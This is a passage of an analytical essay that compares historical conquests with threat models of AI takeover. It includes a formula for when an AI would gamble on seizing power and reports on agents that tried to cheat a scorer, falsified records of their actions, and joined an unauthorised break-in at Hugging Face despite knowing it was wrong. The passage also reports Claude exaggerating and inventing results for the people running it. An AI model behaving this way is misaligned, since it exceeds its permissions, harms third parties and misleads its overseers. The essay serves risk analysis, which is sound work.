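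Kokotajlo later suggested that the conquests are also precedents for what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong enough to win. Pizarro was treacherous, but he attacked on his second day in Cajamarca, when he was about as weak as he would ever be. The East India Company fits the pattern better, because it traded under Mughal law for decades after its defeat in 1690 and fought for territory only after the empire had broken up. But the Company turned to conquest when circumstances changed, and its directors in 1690 were not concealing a plan to conquer India. An AI system might change course in the same way without ever having deceived anyone.

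The Mexica can also illustrate a different argument, in which an AI system wins with technology that its victims could not have foreseen. A warrior who knew everything about obsidian could not have worked out that a metal tube would kill him from across a field. This argument is closer to the position of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. The Spaniards' guns were old in Europe, so Cortés could astonish the Mexica with an imported technique. An AI system would have to invent a technique to astonish everyone on earth, because it would have nowhere to import one from. Anyone who uses the Mexica in this way therefore gives up the claim that a takeover needs no invention.

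In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) treat Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the closest thing to a standard case for AI doom. They think such stories cannot be shown to be false. The example of the Mexica does little to answer this objection, because nobody can produce evidence in advance about a weapon that nobody can foresee.

### People who control AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, cites Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque to argue that the people who control superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, could quite possibly overthrow the US government. He thinks that even without robots, the AI could hack undefended military and election systems, win over generals and voters, and outcompete whole countries economically, and that it could design a biological weapon and pay someone in bitcoin to make it. He says better technology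 and greater cunning gave the conquerors "an utterly decisive advantage".

Aschenbrenner links to Kokotajlo's essay but uses the conquests as examples of overwhelming superiority, whereas Kokotajlo used them to show how little superiority a conqueror needs. Aschenbrenner leaves out the Indigenous armies, the smallpox and the Inca civil war, gives Pizarro about 300 men instead of 168, and writes that the Portuguese conquered the Indian Ocean, though they never managed to close it to other traders. Just before discussing the conquests, he predicts entirely new weapons, so his forecast as a whole does not depend on familiar techniques.

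In one respect, a takeover by people using AI is the closest match to the conquests. Cortés and Pizarro were people with ordinary human ambitions, using weapons they controlled. If AI systems reliably obey whoever gives them orders, we can imagine a general or a chief executive as the conqueror without assuming that the systems have aims of their own. However, someone who seizes power in his own country is carrying out a coup, and past coups would be better evidence than Cortés about how often that works.

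The conquests do suggest one way AI could make a takeover by humans easier. Cortés depended on followers who could desert him, and thousands of his allies went home during the siege of Tenochtitlan. The East India Company had to pay its sepoys and respect their caste rules, and they still sometimes mutinied. A ruler whose AI systems did most of the work of soldiers, officials and spies would need far fewer people to cooperate.

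### The AI company as the East India Company

In a 2025 essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the political scientist Allison Stanger compares AI companies with the East India Company and calls their growing power the "AI Raj". In the extract in The Jackpot's *The AI Raj*, she describes how a company chartered to trade and defend its trade was collecting taxes from about 20 million people by 1765. Her main modern example is the Department of Government Efficiency, whose staff gained access to federal payment systems in early 2025 in the name of cutting waste. A summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center quotes the three forms she expects such power to take: control of information systems, the use of critical infrastructure as a weapon, and cryptocurrency beyond public accountability.

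Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, writes that the same company trains a model, owns the machines it runs on and changes the rules for using it whenever it likes. Customers can't take their history with one company's system to a competitor. She wants them to have the right to, much as people can keep their phone number when they change carriers.

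She claims in her 2025 essay that power in India shifted so gradually that few contemporaries noticed. Indian rulers did notice, and three of them had fought the Company at Buxar the year before it received the diwani. The Company started as a trader, but it needed soldiers to become a government. William Dalrymple addresses this point more directly in an August 2026 essay for the New York Times. In the version carried by DT Next, *How the world’s most powerful company was dismantled*, he acknowledges that technology companies have no standing armies and have conquered no territory, but notes that Ukraine's forces relied on Elon Musk's Starlink satellites for communications and drone control after Russian strikes in 2022. In 2019 he had written that modern companies, thankfully, had no regiments, and he now calls that the conclusion of "a more innocent age".

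Dalrymple's account is encouraging in one way, because the British government did eventually take control. Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint* quotes his conclusion that "states can master corporations". But Parliament began trying Warren Hastings in 1788, acquitted him in 1795, and did not take India from the Company until 1858, after the great rebellion. The British Crown then ruled Indians in the Company's place. The Company's history is therefore evidence that a state can eventually control a corporation it created, but much weaker evidence that the people the corporation rules can free themselves.

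The Company resembles an AI system more in its relations with London than in its wealth or lobbying. Most British politicians opposed further conquests for decades after Plassey, but letters to India took months to arrive, so the Company's officers there could start a war before anyone in London had heard of the quarrel. They were agents whose employers had given them broad goals and could not supervise them closely. People worry about AI systems that act on their own for the same reason.

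### An easy takeover or a gamble

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who writes on AI risk, distinguishes between easy and risky takeovers, which helps to classify the conquistadors' case. He argues that the classic case for AI risk depends heavily on the assumption that some AI systems will be able to take over very easily, by many routes and with a very high chance of success. If that assumption is right, small flaws in a system's motives could be enough to cause disaster. If a takeover is a risky gamble with only a few possible routes, a system has to weigh how much it would gain, how bad failure would be, and how well it could do by cooperating. It may also have inhibitions, such as an aversion to lying or to harming people, that rule out those routes.

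We can write the choice as a comparison. Let *p* be the system's chance of success, *S* the value it places on success, *F* the value it places on failing, and *B* the value of its best peaceful alternative. Let *I* be the cost it attaches to doing things it is averse to. It gains from an attempt only if

*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* − *I* > *B*,

which means that its chance of success has to be greater than

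(*B* + *I* − *F*)/(*S* − *F*).

Suppose an AI system values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and peaceful cooperation at 60. With no inhibitions, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. An inhibition worth 20 raises the threshold to 80 per cent. But if success is nearly certain, the system gains from trying unless cooperation and its inhibitions together are worth almost as much as success. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows how an AI system would value such outcomes or whether it would calculate at all.

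Cortés had a very low threshold because he had made himself an outlaw by defying the governor of Cuba, and he could expect prison or worse if he went home with nothing. If his peaceful alternative was worth 5 on the same scale, any chance of success above 5 per cent was worth taking. Many of Pizarro's men had bought their weapons on credit. The conquistadors were unusually willing to risk everything, and a society that sends out enough men like them will sometimes conquer an empire.

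All the conquests in Kokotajlo's essay were gambles, as he knew. They are evidence that a much weaker party can succeed in a takeover, but not that it would be easy. The conquistadors were dangerous partly because of their appetite for risk. If an AI takeover would also be a gamble, an AI system with the same skills but without that appetite might not attempt one. But an AI system might also be even more reckless than the conquistadors if its developers planned to shut it down and it didn't care what happened afterwards under human control.

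### Conquerors that people build themselves

The Mexica had no part in shaping Cortés, whereas AI developers choose how a system is trained, can test it before they release it, and can turn it off. If the Mexica could have raised a hundred versions of Cortés from childhood, tested each with staged temptations, and let into the palace only one that behaved well, they would have had much less to fear from him.

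They might also have kept a few who recognized that the temptations were staged. Carlsmith considers it an open empirical question whether developers can shape an AI system's motives well enough. He is unimpressed by the argument that most possible motives would be dangerous, and borrows a comparison from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but cars work because people select the arrangement. Imprecise training might be enough to deter a system that had only a few risky routes to power. It would be less reassuring if the system were clever enough to find a route its training had not covered.

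AI systems also start with access that invaders had to win. Cortés had to cross an ocean, find interpreters and march inland before he saw Tenochtitlan, whereas companies give AI systems access to their code, accounts and correspondence so that the systems can do useful work. Servants and soldiers who turned on the people they served would be better precedents. The sultans of Egypt bought and trained slave soldiers, who killed the reigning sultan in 1250 and, with their successors, ruled the country until 1517. Indian soldiers in the East India Company's army, known as sepoys, rebelled in 1857 but were defeated.

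Whether this difference makes a takeover harder depends mostly on how well training and testing work. They could give people a defence that the conquered societies lacked, but if they fail and nobody notices, the system will already be operating within the society it could take over. Experiments on AI systems can show which is more likely, but the history of Mexico and Peru can't.

### Warnings that both sides have read

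Atahualpa knew nothing of what had happened to the Mexica, whereas people today have read about both conquests and about AI takeover. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, written before he did his reading, Kokotajlo thought it 65 per cent likely that he would find blunders such as a failure even to consider that Cortés might kidnap the emperor. By contrast, everyone now responsible for AI safety has at least considered that a takeover could happen.

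A warning doesn't help much if people lack the time or the means to act on it. Japan's rulers had both. But the Incas of 1536 understood cavalry and still couldn't stop it on flat ground, and India's rulers had decades of warning about the Company but failed to hold an alliance together.

AI systems are trained on the same histories. Some people already know whatever such a system learns from human writing, but its victims may not. Few hospitals, for example, employ anyone who knows as much about breaking into computers as the best attackers do. A system with specialist knowledge of computing, law, finance and persuasion could have an advantage over most of the people it dealt with, even if it used only old techniques. People could reduce that advantage by consulting specialists or AI systems of their own.

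AI systems don't learn only from writing, however. AlphaGo, a program for playing Go, improved by playing against itself. Aschenbrenner mentions a game it won against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, in which its 37th move surprised expert players. A system that practised hacking or negotiation against itself might discover methods nobody had written down. These would be inventions in the sense defined earlier, even though they required no new science.

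Human foreknowledge therefore probably makes a takeover harder, because it removes the kind of surprise that Pizarro relied on. The historical evidence that information matters is strong, but only tests of AI systems can show how much they could surprise people with methods they had taught themselves.

### Copies, chips and electricity

Cortés waited months for ships to bring him a few hundred men, whereas an AI system can copy itself onto any suitable computer in the time it takes to transfer a file. Suppose a company's chips can run 200,000 copies, each working at five times human speed. A person works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so a copy that never stopped would do the work of about 22 people (5 × 8,760/2,000), and all the copies would do the work of about 4.4 million. This assumes that each copy works as well as a person and that the copies can divide up the work without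 interfering with one another. Copies can also share experience directly, while Pizarro had to learn from Cortés by talking to him.

Copies of an AI system can't make their own chips or electricity, at least at first. In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected the largest training cluster of about 2026 to need roughly a gigawatt, as much as the Hoover Dam or a large nuclear reactor provides. He expected one of about 2030 to need 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of US electricity production, and called power probably the biggest constraint on supply. An AI system running in such a cluster would depend on people for chips and electricity, much as Townsend thinks Cortés depended on his hosts for every meal during his first months in Tenochtitlan.

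The Mexica let months go by before they cut off that food. People might be as slow to cut off electricity, especially if hospitals, banks and armies depended on the same data centres. Some AI systems may not need large data centres. Stanger describes a laptop chip for AI agents, announced by Nvidia and Microsoft in May 2026, that can run a model with 120 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). She calls such a model close to the frontier, which probably overstates its ability. But a system that could spread copies of itself over millions of home computers would be harder to cut off than one in a single building, though each copy would be weaker.

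An AI system would also need robots or people to do physical work. Aschenbrenner thinks robotics might cause a delay of a few years at most, because he regards it as mainly a software problem that AI systems could solve. In the meantime, a system could pay people to do this work. Copying itself would help a system expand quickly, but its dependence on chips and power would make it more vulnerable than the conquistadors were to people acting together against it.

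The two cases also differ in where reinforcements come from after a failure. If Cortés had died in Tlaxcala, Spain could have sent someone else, and the Mexica could not have stopped it. After a failed AI takeover, new systems would come from companies whose work human governments could halt or change. This makes repeated attempts less dangerous than they were for the Mexica, provided that people recognize the first attempt as an attempted takeover.

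### Who would join an AI system, and why

Tlaxcala joined Cortés to bring down Tenochtitlan. The Tlaxcalans did not think of themselves and the Mexica as fellow Indians facing Europeans. Similar rivalries could give people a reason to help an AI system against other people. People now have a much clearer idea of humanity as a whole, but governments still worry more about one another than about AI. Stanger complains that whenever anyone proposes more openness in AI, the standard objection is that the United States is in a race with China.

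Many of an AI system's helpers would probably not know they were helping it to take over. Some would be contractors working for an anonymous employer, and others would be generals, ministers or company directors who thought they were using the system to beat a rival. Kokotajlo pointed out that the Spanish and Mexica armies looked fairly similar on paper, since both were mostly men on foot with shields, but that a few horses and cannon still made an enormous difference. He thought AI might likewise give an army such as North Korea's a much greater advantage than a list of its equipment would suggest. A weak government with strong enemies would have good reason to accept that help.

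A few people might join knowingly. Barnett has written that he sees no strong reason to prefer human values to those of AI systems, which he expects to be conscious. He would be happy to give some control over the future to AI systems that don't share human values. He rejects violence and wants them to gain that influence lawfully, but his view shows that a thoughtful person can decline to see humanity as his side.

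An AI system would also have to persuade its allies that it would keep its promises. The Spaniards let Tlaxcala keep some of its privileges for decades, partly because they still needed friends, but they broke agreements with many others. A system that expected to need human help for a long time might have good reason to be a reliable partner, but its allies could be fairly sure of good treatment only while it still needed them.

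The conquests are most useful on the question of whether people will help a dangerous outsider against a familiar enemy. Mexico, Peru and India all give strong evidence that they will. We can only guess whether people would do the same for an outsider that was not human, but governments and companies are already handing work to AI systems to keep up with their competitors.

### Defenders with AI of their own

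The Incas could capture horses but couldn't breed enough of them for a cavalry. AI spreads more easily, so people threatened by one AI system would often have other systems nearly as good. In this respect the future may look more like India, where the Marathas soon had drilled infantry and modern guns, or Ethiopia, where Menelik bought rifles from the Europeans who later invaded.

Defenders may not get equally capable AI soon enough, though. Stanger notes that in April 2026 Anthropic offered its most capable model to about 50 selected partners instead of releasing it publicly. She objects that a single company made that decision, but it also left most potential defenders without the best system for a while. Defenders may also have to repair every weakness in a country's computers, while an attacker needs to find only a few.

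A more serious problem is that a defending AI system might not be loyal. Unlike Menelik's rifles at Adwa, it could have its own preferences about who wins, as the European officers in Sindhia's army did. The Company persuaded many of those officers to leave him just as the war began in 1803. If the attacking and defending systems were copies of one model, or had learned the same motives from similar training, the defenders might side with the attackers. People would be much safer with weaker systems that they had good reason to trust, or with several systems built in different ways.

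The conquests show how valuable it can be for defenders to have weapons equal to their attackers'. Similarly, AI makes a takeover harder if defenders get it in time and it does what they want.

### Rival systems and rival Spaniards

Kokotajlo inferred from the Spaniards' quarrels that a divided group can still conquer, so rivalry among AI systems might not protect people. In Mexico, the army sent to arrest Cortés ended up strengthening him. In Peru, the Pizarros' war with Almagro gave Manco some relief in Vilcabamba but never came close to driving the Spaniards out.

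European governments could also cooperate at other people's expense while fighting one another elsewhere. In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed how to divide lands neither had yet seen. In 1900 eight powers sent troops to China together to put down the Boxer uprising, though several of them would be at war with one another by 1914. One online commenter imagined a Native American prophet who expected the laws that kept peace among Europeans to protect his own nation too, and who would have been disastrously wrong. The commenter expected people to make the same mistake about AI systems.

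Rivalry among conquering powers sometimes protected weaker peoples, especially those with a state that could bargain with each side. Siam stayed independent between British and French colonies partly because neither power wanted the other to have it, and Menelik of Ethiopia got many of his rifles from Italy's rivals. In bargaining with rival AIs, people who own the data centres and write the laws would start with more leverage than either Siam or Ethiopia had.

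Carlsmith is more hopeful about preventing any one AI system from gaining a decisive strategic advantage than about preventing a group of systems with different aims from taking over together. Competition between systems could also make them attack too early. Cortés had reason to hurry because another Spaniard might have conquered Mexico first. An AI system that expected a more capable one to replace it within months might likewise attempt a takeover while its chances were still poor. People would be more likely to survive such an attempt, and it would give them a warning that the Mexica never had.

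Rivalry among AI systems therefore changes a takeover, but it is unclear whether it makes one harder or easier. History has examples of both, and there is no strong reason to think that AI systems would divide as European kingdoms did. Systems with a common origin might trust one another more easily than Spain and Portugal did, or they might be able to deceive one another more thoroughly.

### Conquest or trade

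Barnett objects to the whole comparison on different grounds. He doubts that any single AI system will be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise, and he expects systems that don't share human values to pursue their aims within the law. He thinks they would seek legal rights, take jobs, and trade their work for property, and that people would gain from the exchange. He thinks genetically engineered people who were cleverer than everyone else would also mostly work within existing institutions. He argues that if different values were enough to make powerful agents violent, we would see far more violent takeovers than we do. Barnett has a stake in the question, since he co-founded an AI company and opposes heavy regulation of AI, but his argument does not depend on that.

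In the earlier formula, legal rights raise *B*, the value of the best peaceful alternative. An AI system that could own property and refuse deletion would have something to lose, unlike one that expected its developers to replace it. If peaceful cooperation was worth 90 instead of 60, the system would need a 90 per cent chance of success before attempting a takeover made sense. But the same rights could raise *p*, its chance of success, by giving it money, allies and computers of its own.

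The East India Company both traded and conquered. For more than half a century after Aurangzeb's forces defeated it, the Company mostly kept to trade, because the Mughal state was strong enough to punish it and trading was profitable. When that state broke up, the Company used the forts, money and contacts it had gained by trading to take Bengal. Its history supports Barnett's argument as long as someone can enforce the law against the stronger party. Laws that bound Europeans in their dealings with one another gave the Mexica and the Incas very little protection, because nobody could enforce those laws on their behalf.

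AI takeover, in the sense used here, could also happen lawfully. If AI systems gradually came to own and run nearly everything, people might permanently lose control of their affairs without anyone breaking a law or using violence. Barnett thinks this outcome would be much better than a violent takeover and need not be very bad. Others would consider it a disaster. Some of that disagreement is about how much it matters whether humans stay in charge, and the history of conquest can't resolve that question.

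## What AI systems have done with known techniques

There is now some direct evidence on whether AI systems can do much with methods people already know, which history can't settle. AI systems carried out real break-ins in 2025 and 2026, and researchers have measured how well such systems persuade people.

### An espionage campaign with standard tools

In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic noticed that someone was using its model, Claude, to break into organizations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

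Human operators chose the targets. AI agents (copies of a model that use other software to carry out long tasks) then looked for weaknesses, broke in and sorted through what they stole. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, while people mainly approved the most important steps. In one example of an attack, the agents worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

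The group relied overwhelmingly on free, standard programs that security testers use every day. It wrote some software of its own, mostly to connect those programs to Claude, and Anthropic describes this work as focused on "integration rather than novel capabilities". The agents used known methods to find weaknesses in particular targets and write code to exploit them. The new element was organization, which let a few people run many break-ins at once, at a speed no human team could match.

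Claude also often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic's estimate of the agents' share rests on its own data, and the company recommends Claude for defence against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in how people interpret this one. If the estimate is about right, the agents were more like the East India Company's sepoys than like Cortés. They did most of the work, while the operators, who had told Claude it was testing defences, made the decisions and kept the proceeds.

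### The message board and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents organized themselves without anyone asking them to. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws, and meant each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two people from METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research found when they later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened.

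Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, found they could leave messages for one another in a shared system, and set up a message board. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and got into its servers.

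The agents were mainly looking for clues about the program that would score their test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained that way. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully on the first night without attacking another company.

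The agents' division of labour was more impressive than their judgement. One agent became a coordinator and, by METR's estimate, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others delegated parts of their assignments, and the group developed shared signals for claiming or vetoing a job. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give the others useful information, occasionally after heavy pressure from a recruiter. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran.

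The break-in began with login details that someone had left exposed online and followed the same broad stages as many human break-ins. The agents devised a few ways to falsify small parts of the record of their actions, and these count as minor inventions if nobody had used them before. But the novelty was mostly in the number of agents and how they worked together.

The agents were much easier to recruit than Cortés's allies had been. They had nearly the same goal, so they had little to bargain over. Of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined it. Their written reasoning shows they recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the others.

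Still, METR found that the agents sometimes fell into conflict, and it can't tell how much of their coordination helped and how much distracted them. By 13 July the agents had found no general way to fool the scorer. METR's evidence is also imperfect, because its three reviewers had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read in six days, and had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI tools. The breach was unusually large, but according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

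### Persuasion against debaters and canvassers

Alliances did more for Cortés and the Company than any single break-in could have, so an AI system's ability to win people over matters more to the comparison than its skill at hacking. The best evidence of this ability comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations.

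In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. As a baseline, other participants chatted about something neutral. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

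| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with the baseline (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but were not measurably more persuasive. The AI normally sent almost 300 words in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's message length and writing speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. People changed their views more when they heard more factual claims, and false claims were about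 as persuasive as true ones.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. Neither showed a lasting effect on a new decision about donating.

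The results are relevant to Kokotajlo's "cunning" because the AI systems seem to have won by producing more argument in the same time. At human speed, they were only about as good as a well-prepared debater. An advantage in quantity could matter a great deal, because one system can hold thousands of conversations at once and return to people whose opinions have drifted back.

But changing a stranger's opinion falls far short of forming an alliance. Tlaxcala's rulers and Sindhia's European officers changed sides because they expected to gain by it. The experiments didn't test whether an AI system could offer such gains and be believed, or include experienced negotiators or politicians.

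### Entry, allies, revenue and rule

Neither break-in gave an AI system lasting control of anything. The difference is easiest to see if we divide a conquest into stages.

| Stage | The conquests | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Hugging Face attack, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Cortés at Veracruz; the Company's fortified ports | A handful of about 30 targets | Hugging Face's servers |
| Allies | Tlaxcala; Mir Jafar and the Bengal bankers | None beyond the operators, who had misled Claude | Other agents in the same test |
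| Revenue | Atahualpa's ransom; the diwani | Stolen information, which went to the human group | None, apart from some use of other people's computers |
| Rule | New Spain; Bengal | None | None |

The agents at Hugging Face got furthest in the second stage. Their group grew as more of them discovered the board, and newcomers could use tools that others had built, much like the growth Kokotajlo described but on a small scale. But they could recruit only from the agents OpenAI had launched. Early on 12 July many of their runs ended at once, for reasons METR could not establish, and the attack lost all the main coordinators METR had identified. The Company could use its revenue to pay for more sepoys, but the agents took nothing that could pay for another agent.

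People also did a lot to cause both events. Spies planned the first. In the second, OpenAI had told its agents to attack software, had given some of them tasks they could not complete, and was using an internal model it described as highly persistent.

Both ended because people intervened, though not very quickly. Anthropic spent ten days banning accounts while it worked out how far the operation extended. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. But METR notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and they kept compromising OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

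The break-ins we know about are a selected sample, as the conquests were, but they are biased towards failures rather than successes, because companies can report only the intrusions they detect. A run of failures in the public record is therefore only somewhat reassuring, since we may not hear about the successes.

### From two Erdős problems to hundreds of manuscripts

Whether conquerors needed inventions matters most if AI systems can't make discoveries. In 2026 it became much harder to argue that they can't, at least in mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten results on long-standing open problems. It also mentions that an unreleased model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős in May.

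Companies had said little about how many attempts failed for each such success. Missing information about failures also makes the conquistadors' success rate hard to estimate. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tried to supply this information for AI in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom picked the 68 most interesting and difficult of the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

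*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives the first results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Extra attempts, many with larger budgets, raised Astra's total to five, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. Epoch AI concluded that such breakthroughs were "real but still fairly uncommon". The test may understate what the systems can do, because writing a proof in Lean can be a huge task in itself. The proof that OpenAI's model produced in May was 18 pages long, and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

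Five weeks later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results, after an unreleased model had worked on about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI claims a full solution in 63 per cent of the groups, which is about 234 problems, or roughly 6 per cent of those the model tried.

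Mathematicians had not verified most of this when it appeared. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42 per cent of the results had a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* says OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was fairly confident in one of the most famous results, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, because it had a certificate, but he added in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far.

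A certificate can also verify a different argument from the one in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found such a mismatch in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. But Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem.

Epoch AI's verdict of early September already looks out of date, even if many of the manuscripts turn out to be wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), last updated on 29 October, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them through OpenAI's release. Anthropic and Google have also reported advances, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

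### Ten Balabans

One of the newest results shows how much an AI system can discover by pushing an existing technique further. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the result on 10 November, though they don't claim to understand all 1,147 pages of the argument.

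The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten found Balaban's programme very complex but saw no obvious obstacle in it, and he thinks "ten Balabans" would have finished it by the 1990s.

The mathematical physicist Peter Woit calls OpenAI's announcement extremely misleading. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official statement of the prize problem excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless its author also establishes further properties. He disputes how much the proof achieves but doesn't identify an error in it. On either view, a machine did work that had remained undone because there weren't enough skilled people to do it.

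Katja Grace argues that discoveries come from large numbers of people, but a company that can run thousands of copies of a competent researcher has large numbers too. Her argument still has force where discovery needs more than thought. Somebody had to take quinine up the Niger to learn whether it kept a crew alive, and a new weapon needs materials, workshops and tests. Mathematics is close to the best case for AI because a computer can check a proof in hours. In computer security, AI systems can also test many of their ideas on a computer, and Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic has reported using Claude to find weaknesses in cryptography.

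Whether conquest requires invention therefore matters less to the plausibility of AI takeover than it did when Kokotajlo wrote in 2020. Someone who believes that it does can no longer dismiss AI takeover for that reason, because AI systems may be able to supply the invention. The question still matters for deciding what to watch for. The agents that broke into Hugging Face made no scientific breakthrough first, so waiting for one would have given a company no warning of the attack.
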